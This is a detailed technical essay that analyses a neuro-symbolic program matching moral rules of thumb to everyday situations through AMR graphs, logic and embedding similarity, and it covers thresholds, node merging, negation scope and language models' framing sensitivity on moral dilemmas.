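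| Threshold | "Hanging up on my cousin" | "Giving money to my cousin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | BAD | BAD |
| 0.90 | BAD | no verdict |
| 0.95 | no verdict | no verdict |

At a threshold of 0.85, the program classifies a gift as wrong because of a rule about phone calls. With these scores, only a threshold between 0.87 and 0.93 gives the right answer for both situations. Finding out how often real rules and situations match requires testing.

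### What a threshold of 0.9 means

Under Chanin and Hunter's formula, a threshold of 0.9 requires a cosine of only 0.8, and two embeddings at right angles, which have nothing in common by this measure, still score 0.5. The prover's default threshold is 0.5, which is reasonable for its default similarity function, the plain cosine. Combined with Chanin and Hunter's formula, that threshold would accept any two words whose cosine is above zero.

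With RoBERTa, unrelated words should score far above 0.5. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) compared 500,000 random pairs of words and word fragments from Wikipedia articles. In RoBERTa's last four layers, which Chanin and Hunter average to get their embeddings, the average cosine was between 0.68 and 0.75, or a score of about 0.84 to 0.87 under their formula. Averaging the layers first may change these figures somewhat. But if random pairs score about 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 is only a third of the way from a random match to a perfect one. The made-up score of 0.87 for "hang-up" and "giving" is therefore realistic.

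The cause is what Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions. Each RoBERTa embedding has 768 numbers, but in the last layer three of them account for about 95% of the average cosine between random pairs. The remedy is to subtract the average value at each of the 768 positions and divide by the standard deviation. In their tests, cosines then agreed better with people's judgements of similarity. Chanin and Hunter could easily add this step, but would have to choose a new threshold.

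### The weakest step

Scoring a proof by its weakest step is easy to understand, and a reader can see which words caused a match to fail. But the score doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. With a threshold of 0.9, a proof with thirteen steps that each score 0.91 would pass, while a proof with twelve perfect steps and one that scores 0.89 would fail.

Weber and colleagues also consider multiplying the scores. The first proof would then score 0.29 and the second 0.89, which seems to better reflect how far to trust them. But long rules would score badly just for being long. For a proof with thirteen imperfect matches to score 0.9, each match would have to score about 0.99.

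*Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (Maene and De Raedt, 2023) describes a more serious problem with using the minimum, which is that two logically equivalent programs can give different scores. Suppose "white" and "grey" score 0.5, as do "grey" and "black", while "white" and "black" score 0.25. To tell the prover that each colour is the same as itself, we could write one general rule, `colour(X) → same(X, X)`, and list the three colours. Or we could write three separate facts: `same(white, white)`, `same(grey, grey)` and `same(black, black)`.

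If the query is whether white is the same as black, the general rule requires X to stand for both colours, so the prover compares them directly and the score is 0.25. With the separate facts, the prover can match both "white" and "black" to "grey" in `same(grey, grey)`. Each match scores 0.5, so the proof also scores 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the program with the general rule would answer no, and the one with separate facts would answer yes.

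Maene and De Raedt proved this for neural theorem provers, but the example relies on only two features, scoring a proof by its weakest step and choosing the best proof. Chanin and Hunter's prover has both. This slightly weakens the case for explicit rules, because an editor who tidied up a set of rules without changing their logical meaning could still change some of the verdicts.

### Merging nodes

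Soft unification compares one word with one word, so it can't help when the rule uses two words where the situation uses one. To handle these cases, Chanin and Hunter also generate simplified versions of each AMR graph. To merge a node, the program replaces it and everything below it with a single node called MERGE, whose embedding is the average of the embeddings it replaces. The program makes every permitted combination of merges for both the rule and the situation, keeps the original graphs, and converts all the graphs to logic.

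The similarity function always compares the embeddings when either node is a merged one. Otherwise, two merged nodes would automatically score 1 because they have the same name, even if one replaced "white dog" and the other "birthday present".

Chanin and Hunter justify merging with the rule "It's good to be nice to dogs" and the situation "being nice to a white dog". They argue that the extra node for "white" breaks the alignment between the two graphs, so the rule no longer matches. But this doesn't follow from their own conversion. If `:TO` stands for whichever role the parser gives the dog, the rule is:

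`nice(N) ∧ :TO(N, D) ∧ dog(D) → GOOD(N)`

And the situation is:

`nice(n) ∧ :TO(n, d) ∧ dog(d) ∧ :ARG1(w, d) ∧ white(w)`

The first three facts satisfy all three conditions exactly, so the proof succeeds with a score of 1. The prover does not need the two facts about whiteness, just as it did not need the fact that the person on the phone was a cousin. The converter's project page has an example about a boy who does not giggle, which also keeps `boy(x)` separate from the description of him. Merging "white" into "dog" would make the match worse, because the prover would then compare "dog" with an average of "white" and "dog". The merge is harmless only because the program also keeps the original graph.

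Merging helps when the extra node is in the rule. For example, the rule "It's good to be nice to other people" should apply to the situation "being nice to a child". The rule's graph has a node for "other" attached to the node for "people", so its condition includes `other(O)`. Nothing in the situation matches `other(O)`, so the proof fails. If the program merges "other people" into one node, the prover can compare the merged embedding with that of "child", and the rule may apply.

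Merging can also remove a word that matters. The rule "It's bad to pet stray dogs" should not apply to "petting my dog". Without merging, it doesn't, because nothing in the situation matches `stray`. But once "stray dogs" is a single node, its embedding may be close enough to that of "dog" for the rule to apply. An average of embeddings doesn't record which words were essential, so only the threshold can prevent this mistake.

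Merging also helps when an extra node separates two nodes that should be connected. In "being nice to a group of dogs", the niceness is directed at the group, and the group consists of dogs. The rule requires the niceness to be directed at a dog, so neither `group` nor `dog` can satisfy both conditions on D. Merging "group of dogs" into one node means the niceness is directed at a node whose embedding is partly "dog".

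Chanin and Hunter limit how much the program can merge. In their main tests, a merged node could combine at most six nodes, since an average of too many words resembles nothing in particular. They also set a minimum depth of 1, which protects the top node of the graph. Merging must be possible one level down, or "white dog" could not become a single node in their own example. But in a rule, the top node is the judgement and the action starts one level down. The whole action in "It's rude to hang up on someone" could therefore collapse, leaving:

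`MERGE(H) → BAD(H)`

Here the proof only compares two embeddings. It no longer requires H to be an act or to have a target, so if the merged embedding were closest to the one for "cousin", the program would label the cousin bad.

In practice, there is often little to merge. In Chanin and Hunter's sample of 10,000 pairs, the median is one merged version per rule and one per situation, mainly because they forbid two kinds of merge. One is any merge that would drop a "not". In "He sees a man who is not small", merging everything about the man would combine "man" with "small" and lose the negation. This restriction is sensible, though it also prevents some useful merges.

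The other ban is on merging some of the graph's mentions of a person or thing but not the rest. In one situation from the dataset, "putting my neighbor's dog's poop in front of their door", the neighbour owns both the dog and the door. If the program merged "their door" on its own, the facts would no longer show that the door was the neighbour's.

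## How often do rules match the situations they should?

Chanin and Hunter tested their program on 10,000 pairs from Social Chemistry 101. Each pair contained a situation and a rule that a crowdworker had written for it, such as "being jealous of my gf" and "It is wrong to be jealous of your partner". A perfect program would prove the rule's verdict for every pair. They then replaced each rule with a different one, picked at random from the dataset, and counted any proof as a mistake. In their example, the situation "being friends with my ex's sister" is paired with the rule "You should always give gifts to people for their birthday".

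The researchers report three scores. Precision is the share of the program's matches that came from the original pairs. Recall is the share of the original pairs that the program matched. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45, below their average of 0.6. Since half of the cases were original pairs, a program that matched every rule to every situation would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67.

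### Threshold and merging

Chanin and Hunter plot the scores as curves and print no values, so the trends are clearer than the exact scores. Raising the similarity threshold increased precision and reduced recall. They then fixed the threshold at 0.925 to study the effect of merging nodes.

Chanin and Hunter varied the maximum number of nodes that one merge could combine. Up to six nodes, larger merges greatly improved recall and F1, with little effect on precision. They find this encouraging because larger merges make the program rely more on embeddings and less on the structure of the graph.

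They also measured each graph's collapsibility, which is how far merging can shrink it. If a graph has n nodes and its smallest merged version has m, its collapsibility is 1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1). This is 0 if no merge is possible and 1 if the whole graph can become one node. They grouped the pairs by the lower of the rule's and the situation's collapsibility. Recall was very low where little merging was possible, but it rose steeply with collapsibility and overtook precision at around 80%. At the highest levels of collapsibility, precision fell slightly, probably because averaging so many embeddings made false matches easier.

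The median rule has seven nodes. To reach 80% collapsibility, it must shrink to two, one for the judgement and one for the entire action. The program's recall was therefore best when the rules had almost no structure left for logical inference.

That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of merging, since sentences that collapse easily are probably simpler in other ways too. The experiment on merge size is better evidence because it used the same pairs throughout. But neither experiment shows how much the logic contributes, because Chanin and Hunter don't report results for a baseline program that compares one embedding of the whole rule with one embedding of the whole situation.

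### Why long rules seldom match

Rules average 13.6 logical terms, including the verdict, and situations average 18.4. The prover can apply a rule only if every condition in it matches a fact in the situation, though the situation can contain extra facts. If a rule has twelve conditions, each with an independent 95% chance of matching, the whole rule matches 54% of the time. At 90% per condition, this falls to 28%.

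Soft unification helps with only about half of the conditions. The average rule has 7.1 concept nodes, so most of its other terms must be roles such as `:ARG1`, which have to match exactly.

Merging can remove roles, but the median of one merged version per rule may overstate how often it is possible. Chanin and Hunter describe the algorithm as including the original graph in its results, but their table's caption refers to alternate trees, so it is unclear whether the count includes the original. If it does, at least half of the rules allowed no merging.

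For example, in the ordinary rule "You shouldn't be friends with your ex's family members", "your" refers back to "you". Merging "your ex's family members" into one node would absorb one mention of this person and leave the other, which the program doesn't allow.

### What the test counts as success

The test measures whether a rule applies to a situation. A match counts as a success even if the resulting verdict is wrong, which can happen when the situation contains a "not".

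Some of the original pairs are also doubtful, because the crowdworkers' rules didn't always judge the main act in the situation. A prover that fails to connect such a rule with its situation loses recall, perhaps unfairly. A very general rule such as "It's wrong to hurt people" could also apply to a randomly chosen situation, and the test would count a correct match as a mistake.

A bigger problem is that random rules are easy to reject. A rule about birthday presents has almost nothing in common with a situation about an ex's sister. A harder test would pair "hanging up on my cousin" with a rule such as "It's rude to phone your cousin at 3am", which also involves a cousin and a telephone but doesn't apply. Random selection seldom produces a pair like this, so the stable precision under larger merges may only mean that the negative cases were too easy.

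The test also had one wrong rule for every right one, whereas a working system might have to search all 260,000 distinct rules. Suppose 20 of them apply to a situation, and the program finds half of these but also matches 1% of the rest. In Chanin and Hunter's test, those rates would give a precision of 98%. In the full search, the program would return 10 correct rules and about 2,600 incorrect ones, a precision of under 0.4%. The rates are made up, but any system that searches a large collection of rules would need a far lower rate of false matches than a balanced test can easily measure.

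### Parser errors

A rule can fail to match because the parser produced one of the graphs incorrectly. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025) describes Smatch, the metric researchers usually use to score parsers. Smatch breaks the parser's graph and a human annotator's graph into small statements, such as "h is an act of hanging up" and "the target of h is s". It then searches for the pairing of nodes that makes the most statements agree, and calculates an F1 score from the matching statements.

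In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) ran six parsers on 1,898 test sentences. The best scored 0.845, and a parser from the family that Chanin and Hunter used scored 0.837. At these scores, if errors were spread evenly, about two conditions in a twelve-condition rule would be wrong.

This estimate is very rough. Smatch penalises wrong sense numbers, which Chanin and Hunter delete anyway, and if a parser makes the same mistake in both graphs, they may still match. But Smatch also gives many errors equal weight. *Automatic Accuracy Prediction for AMR Parsing* (2019) notes that missing a negation can lower a parser's score no more than choosing the wrong sense of a word, even though the missing negation may be a much more serious error. Mansouri points out that a single overall score doesn't show which part of a graph is wrong. A wrong role makes Chanin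 and Hunter's program fail, so they would need to know how often parsers get the roles right in rules of thumb.

Long rules are again at a disadvantage. Ho trained four small language models to produce AMR graphs, and the best, a version of Llama 3.2, scored 0.804 on the standard test. On a larger set of sentences with reference graphs produced by other parsers, its score fell from 0.90 for graphs two levels deep to 0.73 for graphs eleven levels deep. Chanin and Hunter's rules average just over five levels deep.

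The models needed this training. Kumar and colleagues also tested two general language models without special training in AMR, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, which scored only 0.12 and 0.09. Neither is among the strongest models of 2026, so these results don't show what the strongest could do.

Parsers can also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026), clinical reviewers examined nine graphs from each of two parsers with extra training on biomedical text and judged the graphs inadequate. A third parser did much better. Eighteen graphs is a tiny sample, but rules of thumb are also an unusual kind of text, so a parser's score on news and forum posts may not predict how well it parses them.

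A program could at least decline to give a verdict when a graph looks unreliable. Kumar and colleagues had each parser produce several candidate graphs for a sentence, and treated disagreement among them as a warning. The best parser's warnings averaged 0.27 on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting graphs at random and 1 is perfect. Warnings were least reliable for sentences of nine words or fewer, which is a problem because the rules average only ten words.

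### Graphs with different shapes

Two correct graphs can also fail to match. One example in the dataset pairs the rule "You shouldn't put dog poop in front of someone's door" with the situation "putting my neighbor's dog's poop in front of their door". The word "dog" describes a kind of poop in the rule but refers to a particular animal with an owner in the situation. A parser would probably use a different role in each case, so the proof would fail even though both graphs contain a dog and its poop.

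Merging "dog poop" into one term in the rule would remove the role that causes the problem and might restore the match, but the rule might then also match a situation about a cat.

### Missing background knowledge

Some matches depend on facts that neither the rule nor the situation states. For "Punching a friend who stole from me," Forbes and colleagues list a rule against betraying a friend. To apply this rule to the theft, a program needs the fact that stealing from a friend is a betrayal. It also needs the fact that friendship is mutual, because the friend in the situation is the thief and the friend in the rule is the victim.

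Similarity scores can't solve this problem. Even if "steal" and "betray" had similar embeddings, the prover would still have the wrong person as the victim. Chanin and Hunter suggest that future work add background knowledge and combine several rules. Someone would have to write that knowledge or find a program that could.

### Opposites

Embeddings can also make a rule match when it shouldn't, because words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. A rule for praising big gifts might then apply to a small one.

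This happens because an embedding reflects the contexts in which people use a word. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Because people say both, a model learns to place "hot" and "cold" close together. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), the problem persists in transformer models, which include RoBERTa.

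Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested three such models with pairs of synonyms, opposites and unrelated words. Cosine similarity distinguished these types poorly, even in the largest model, Llama 3.1. But a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers recognised opposites with up to 98% accuracy in Llama 3.1 and 73% in GPT-2, so those numbers contain information that is lost when they are reduced to a cosine. None of the three models has RoBERTa's design, so the exact figures may not apply to Chanin and Hunter's program, but a trained classifier looks like a promising replacement for their similarity function.

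Chanin and Hunter discuss the reverse problem, where the program misses a match. For example, a rule about "gifts that aren't too big" should apply to a "small gift". They suggest adding the formula `big(X) → ¬small(X)` when needed, which also implies that anything small is not big.

This would work in an ordinary prover, but soft unification could break it. If "big" and "small" score above the threshold, the fact that a gift is small can match both words in the formula. The gift would then count as both big and small, which the formula rules out. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so every verdict would become provable, though a given prover might not find the proofs. To use the formula safely, Chanin and Hunter would also have to keep the two words from matching each other.

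Their test would rarely detect mistakes about opposites, because a randomly chosen rule is very unlikely to differ from the right one only in having "big" where the situation has "small".

### Adding the missing premises

Feng and Hunter try to supply missing knowledge and catch opposites in the same system, which they built for arguments with unstated premises. It works in five steps:

1. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim, and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from the premise to the claim.
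2. A parser and a converter turn all the sentences into logic. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes `arg0(walk, tiger) ∧ location(walk, cage)`.
3. The program turns each part back into a short phrase, such as "tiger walk", and uses embeddings to find the closest premise phrase for each phrase in the claim. "Tiger move" and "tiger walk" score 0.85, so at a threshold of 0.6 they match.
4. A second language model checks each matched pair for contradiction. It gives "tiger sleep" and "tiger walk" a contradiction score of 85 out of 100, so at a threshold of 80 the program treats one as the negation of the other.
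5. A SAT solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, receives the premises and the negation of the claim. If they can't all be true, the claim follows.

Comparing phrases is better than comparing words because a phrase keeps an action together with its participant. The contradiction check is also a sensible way to handle opposites, since it could make "small gift" the negation of "big gift" even if the two phrases looked similar.

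Feng and Hunter tested the system on two datasets, neither of which is about norms. ARCT contains arguments, such as one about whether online comment sections have failed. ANLI contains pairs of events from short stories. In one, Jane teaches piano to students, and later spends a morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing link is that none of her students had a lesson that day. For 250 cases in which the claim should follow, the system proved these shares:

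| Premises added | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The dataset's own missing premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated step | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated steps | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated steps | 0.716 | 0.560 |

The rise is large, but a system that always answered "it follows" would score 1 on this measure. In the top row, the system proved about half of the ANLI claims with no linking premise, although a story's second event rarely follows logically from its first. For example, Jane's coffee doesn't follow from her job. Many of these proofs presumably succeeded because the matching was too loose.

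Longer chains could help for a similar reason. The system's formulas contain "and" and "not" but no "if-then", so a generated premise adds phrases for the claim to match instead of working as a rule. DeepSeek also receives the claim as input when it generates the premises, so it can use words from the claim. This may be why one generated step helped so much more than the premise that came with the dataset.

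Other results from Feng and Hunter better show whether the system can tell good premises from bad ones. The researchers used equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful chains, and picked the thresholds that gave the best F1 for each answer. Always giving the same answer would score about 0.67 for that answer. With three steps, the F1 for "it follows" was no better than this, at 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. For "it does not follow", the scores were 0.75 and 0.72. So the system distinguishes between the chains, but only modestly.

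A follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), used 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The system had to decide whether the first statement supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Its accuracy rose from 0.426 without added premises to 0.555 with four generated steps, compared with 0.333 for guessing.

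But this time Feng and Hunter told DeepSeek whether to write premises that supported the claim or contradicted it. It wrote none for unrelated pairs. The experiment therefore tests whether the logic can reproduce a relationship that they had already given DeepSeek. They had asked for six steps and discarded the last because it very often repeated the claim.

A system for norms would have to determine which rules apply. It would also need the variables and "if-then" that Feng and Hunter's formulas lack, because a rule about hanging up has to cover people it doesn't name. Generated premises could supply the fact that stealing from a friend is a betrayal, but they could just as easily connect a situation to the wrong rule. For example, a language model might write that friendship is a gift if asked to link "being friends with my ex's sister" to the rule about birthday presents.

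## Why does negation produce wrong or missing verdicts?

One rule in Social Chemistry 101 is "It's expected that you'll buy Christmas presents for the kids in your life". A crowdworker wrote it for the situation "not buying my roommate's kids Christmas presents this year". Chanin and Hunter print this pair as a sample of their data. Any reader can see that the rule counts against the narrator, but Chanin and Hunter's program can't reach that verdict.

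"Expected" presumably becomes GOOD, the closest of the four verdicts. If `:FOR` stands for whichever role the parser gives the children, a simplified version of the rule is:

`buy(B) ∧ :ARG1(B, P) ∧ present(P) ∧ :FOR(B, K) ∧ kid(K) → GOOD(B)`

The condition requires an act of buying. In a correct translation of the situation, nobody buys the presents, so the prover returns no verdict. If the parser or the converter loses the "not", the translated facts include a purchase, and the prover returns GOOD.

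The rule doesn't imply the BAD verdict a reader expects, because "if A, then B" doesn't cover cases without A. The program also can't safely assume that omitting a good act is always bad. Keeping both kidneys isn't bad, even though giving one to a stranger is good. The word "expected" does imply that not buying presents is a lapse, but the converter loses this implication when it writes GOOD. The program would need a separate rule against not buying presents, but the crowdworkers had instructions not to write a rule's mirror image.

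Chanin and Hunter's matching test counts any proof of the rule's verdict as a success, so here it counts a program that drops the "not" as a success and one that translates the sentence correctly as a failure.

Another of their four sample pairs has the same problem in reverse. The rule is "It's bad to be an enabler of harmful behavior", and the situation is "not wanting to enable my grandparents hurting themselves". If the program missed the "not", it would condemn someone for behaving well, and the test would count this as a success too. Chanin and Hunter don't report how many of their 10,000 situations contain a "not", so it is unclear how much this affects their scores.

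### Four things to keep apart

These sentences about a haircut are easy to confuse in a formula:

| | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Negated act | "I didn't ask my sister before cutting her hair" | No asking took place |
| Negated verdict | "It isn't good to cut your sister's hair" | The act is not good, but it may be neutral |
| Obligation not to act | "You must not cut your sister's hair" | Leaving her hair alone is required |
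| Unstated fact | "I cut my sister's hair" | She may or may not have agreed |

AMR can distinguish a prohibition from the absence of a duty. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013), which set out the modern form of AMR, gives the examples "The boy must not go" and "The boy doesn't have to go". Both graphs have a node for obligation and a node for going. The negation mark, `:polarity -`, is on the going node in "must not go" and on the obligation node in "doesn't have to go". If a parser puts the mark one node too low, "You don't have to lend your car" becomes "You must not lend your car". Chanin and Hunter's four verdicts can't express either sentence properly, because obligations need the operators of deontic logic.

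Unstated facts cause a different problem. Take the made-up rule "It's wrong to cut someone's hair without their consent". Its condition has a negative part, which is that the person never agreed. First-order logic treats this part as true only if the prover can prove it. Many databases instead treat whatever they can't prove as false, which makes sense for a train timetable, because a train that isn't listed probably doesn't run. The two policies give different verdicts:

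| Situation | First-order logic | Unproved means false |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting my sister's hair after she agreed | no verdict | no verdict |
| Cutting my sister's hair, though she never agreed | BAD | BAD |
| Cutting my sister's hair | no verdict | BAD |

Under the timetable policy, a program would condemn a barber whenever nobody had mentioned the customer's consent. First-order logic avoids this, but it gives no verdict both when the sister agreed and when nobody knows whether she did. A program could tell these cases apart by also trying to prove that she agreed. If it can prove neither that she agreed nor that she didn't, it should ask.

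### Where the "not" goes

Bos handles negation with one more clause in his translation from AMR to logic. As before, φ is the formula with a blank that connects a node to the one above it:

- A node `(x / P :R A :polarity -)` becomes `¬∃x(P(x) ∧ [A with R(x, _)] ∧ φ(x))`.

The "not" therefore covers the marked node, everything below it and its link to the node above. Moving the mark, or rearranging the graph around it, changes the meaning:

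| Top node | Marked node | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| giggle | giggle | `¬∃e(giggle(e) ∧ ∃x(boy(x) ∧ ARG0(e, x)))` | No boy giggled |
| giggle | boy | `∃e(giggle(e) ∧ ¬∃x(boy(x) ∧ ARG0(e, x)))` | There was giggling, but not by a boy |
| boy | giggle | `∃x(boy(x) ∧ ¬∃e(giggle(e) ∧ ARG0(e, x)))` | There is a boy who didn't giggle |

AMR can reverse its arrows, so whether the boy or the giggling is at the top makes a logical difference only when there is negation. Pustejovsky, Xue and Lai (2019) point out in *Modeling Quantification and Scope in Abstract Meaning Representations* that one AMR graph can mean either that no passenger survived or that some passenger didn't. Bos's clause always produces the first reading when the verb is at the top. For a norm about hospitality, the two readings would be that the host thanked none of the guests or that the host forgot to thank one of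 them.

A program can also lose the "not" by treating the graph as a flat list of facts, as the later paper *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR* explains. "Mary left yesterday" becomes three facts: there was a leaving, Mary did it, and it was yesterday. A program can safely drop the last fact and conclude that Mary left. "Mary did not leave" also becomes three facts: there was a leaving, Mary did it, and its polarity is negative. If the program drops the last fact here, it wrongly concludes that Mary left.

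Chanin and Hunter avoid this by using Bos's translation, which puts a "not" around the relevant part of the formula. This matters because their prover ignores any facts that a rule doesn't need. It can safely ignore that a dog is white, but not that the act never happened.

Negation also reverses the effect of extra detail. Petting a white dog implies petting a dog, but not petting a white dog doesn't imply petting no dog. Similarly, the narrator who bought nothing for the roommate's kids may have bought presents for a niece, so even a rule against buying no presents for any kids would not strictly apply.

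### One event or every event

Chanin and Hunter's converter replaces the variables in a situation with constants. This is safe when a sentence states that something exists, but not when the variable is inside a negation.

The sentence "there is no going by the boy", or `¬∃g(go(g) ∧ ARG0(g, b))`, rules out every going by the boy. If a constant replaces the variable, the formula becomes `¬(go(g) ∧ ARG0(g, b))`, which means only that one particular thing, `g`, is not a going by the boy. That would still be true if he went on another occasion, `g2`. To keep the original meaning, the formula needs a variable that covers everything, as in `¬go(G) ∨ ¬ARG0(G, b)`.

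The converter makes this mistake by default. In an example on its page in PyPI, the public index of Python software, the converter's output for the boy who did not giggle is `boy(x) ∧ ¬(:ARG0(e, x) ∧ giggle(e))`, where `e` is a constant. The option that adds Bos's quantifiers gives the correct formula.

In the haircut example, the mistake leads to a missing verdict. "She never agreed" would rule out only one act of agreeing. The prover could not show that there were no other such acts, so the rule against cutting hair without consent would not apply.

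Rules against omissions have a further problem. Chanin and Hunter don't print a complete example, but their conversion steps would turn "It's rude not to thank someone" into something like this, leaving out the person:

`¬thank(T) → BAD(T)`

Since T can stand for anything, the rule means that everything other than an act of thanking, such as breakfast, is bad. For the situation "not thanking my cousin", the converter would supply the fact `¬thank(t)`, and the prover would conclude `BAD(t)`. This verdict looks right only because two errors cancel out. If someone corrected the fact to mean that nothing in the situation was an act of thanking, the rule would make everything in the situation bad, including the cousin.

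The underlying difficulty is that an omission leaves no act for the verdict to describe. A better rule would judge the person instead:

`received-help(P) ∧ ¬∃T(thank(T) ∧ ARG0(T, P)) → AT-FAULT(P)`

In English, anyone who received help and thanked nobody is at fault.

Feng and Hunter, who use the same kind of translation for arguments with missing premises, also print a formula with a misplaced "not". For "The boy does not want to go", they give:

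`∃w(∃b(want(w) ∧ arg0(w, b) ∧ boy(b) ∧ ¬∃g(arg1(w, g) ∧ go(g) ∧ arg0(g, b))))`

This means that a boy wants something, and that what he wants is not his own going. It would be true of a boy who wants an ice cream, even if he also wants to go. The "not" should cover the wanting:

`∃b(boy(b) ∧ ¬∃w(want(w) ∧ arg0(w, b) ∧ ∃g(arg1(w, g) ∧ go(g) ∧ arg0(g, b))))`

An AMR convention may be partly responsible. Banarescu and colleagues give "The boy doesn't think the team will win" and "The boy thinks the team won't win" the same graph, which negates "win" rather than "think". English speakers often say "I don't want to go" when they mean that they want to stay. But Feng and Hunter's formula doesn't mean that the speaker wants to stay either, because wanting ice cream is enough to make it true.

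Replacing the variables with constants turns the formula into `arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy))`. A program can then derive `arg0(want, boy)`, meaning that the boy wants something, from a sentence about what he doesn't want. The situation about not wanting to enable the grandparents has the same structure, so a program could make the same error and attribute to the narrator a desire that the text denies.

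### Should a program merge across a "not"?

Chanin and Hunter do not let their program make a merge that would remove a "not". The program therefore cannot merge a negated verb or any node above it, but it can still merge a phrase below the verb, such as "Christmas presents". Recall was higher where more merging was possible, so they suggest relaxing this ban in future.

If the program merged "not buying Christmas presents" into one node, the node's average embedding would probably be close to the one for "buying Christmas presents", because the phrases share most of their words. The rule would then match and the prover would return GOOD. This would count as an improvement in recall on the test, so some of the recall lost to the ban comes from matches the program shouldn't make.

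The ban also blocks some useful merges. In "not saying thank you", a program could merge everything that the "not" covers and then mark the merged node as negative. This would allow for differences in wording without losing the negation. It wouldn't work for the whole phrase "a man who is not small", where the "not" covers only part of what the program would merge.

### Marking scope in the graph

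Bos's later paper proposes a repair to AMR itself. It gives each node a number that places it in a context, and then lists how the contexts are related. Slightly simplified, three of its examples are:

```
A woman didn't smile:
(e /1/ smile :ARG0 (x /2/ woman))   {2:¬1}

No woman smiled:
(e /1/ smile :ARG0 (x /1/ woman))   {2:¬1}

The woman didn't smile:
(e /1/ smile :ARG0 (x /3/ woman))   {3<1, 2:¬1}
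```

The constraint `2:¬1` means that context 2 contains the denial of context 1. In "A woman didn't smile", the woman is in context 2, outside the denial, so she exists and the denial covers only her smiling. In "No woman smiled", the woman and the smiling are both in context 1, so the denial covers both. The constraint `3<1` means that context 1 presupposes context 3, as "the woman" presupposes that there is a woman.

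Possessive phrases such as "my roommate's kids" behave the same way, since the kids exist whether or not anyone buys them presents. For the Christmas situation, the kids would be in context 3, the buying and the presents would be in context 1, and the constraints would be `{3<1, 2:¬1}`. A converter could then use a constant for the kids and a variable for the buying.

The repair keeps the rest of the graph unchanged, so people could add it to existing collections of AMR graphs. Bos suggests giving every node the number 1 automatically, correcting a sample by hand for negation, "every" and phrases with "the", and training a program to do the rest. Some contexts, such as context 2 in "No woman smiled", contain no node, and Bos concedes that annotators may find these unintuitive. Chanin and Hunter's parser produces ordinary AMR, so they would also need a new parser or a second program to add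 the numbers. Even a perfect graph would not specify what verdict an omission deserves.

Pustejovsky and colleagues instead add a `scope` node at the top of the graph, which lists the parts of the sentence in order of scope. *Intensionalizing Abstract Meaning Representations* (Williamson, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) combines this node with the `:content` role for what people only believe or want. Without such a role, a program that treats the graph as a flat list can infer "the girl is sick" from "the boy believes that the girl is sick".

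In *Universal Dependencies to Logical Forms with Negation Scope*, Fancellu, Reddy and colleagues (2017) build formulas from a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead of AMR, using a short list of negative words such as "no" and "nobody". Their method distinguishes "No man came" from "Not every man came". Norms need this distinction too, because being free to ignore some text messages doesn't mean being free to ignore them all.

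### Language models and "should not"

A language model can judge a situation without any of these formulas, but its answer may still depend on whether the question contains "not". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or with "He should not rob the store".

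Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with "should" 24% of the time across the dilemmas and with "should not" 23% of the time. They usually rejected both. Larger commercial models did better overall, but not on every dilemma. In the robbery dilemma, the American models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he should not.

Someone who thinks an act is allowed but not required can consistently reject both statements, just as ¬BAD doesn't imply GOOD. To check whether this view explained the models' answers, two people read 198 of the responses, including the models' reasoning, and classified the view each one expressed. Only one response treated the act as allowed but not required. In 13% of the responses, and 32% of those from the small models, the reasoning contradicted the model's decision.

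By this human classification, 34% of responses supported the act when the question used "should" and 26% when it used "should not". The wording therefore affected support for the act less than the models' one-word answers suggested. The format may have contributed to the mistakes, since the models had to give their decision before their reasoning.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the companion audit *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) told 23 models to consider the ethics before deciding. Support for an act still differed by an average of 52 percentage points between the most and least favourable of four wordings. This figure overstates the effect of "not", because two of the wordings also mentioned the goal of the act. The audit also counts disagreement with "should not" as support for the act, an inference the other paper treats more carefully.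 Switching on reasoning mode made answers more consistent in some cases but not all.

Models may also favour omissions over actions. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first scenario, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model is asked whether it would tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the model is asked whether it would stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both questions lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, so it seems to prefer inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

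Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to both questions in 55% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Within each model family, the larger model did so less often. These rates are probably higher than in everyday cases, because the researchers chose scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% for the chosen scenarios and 12% for a sample of the rest.

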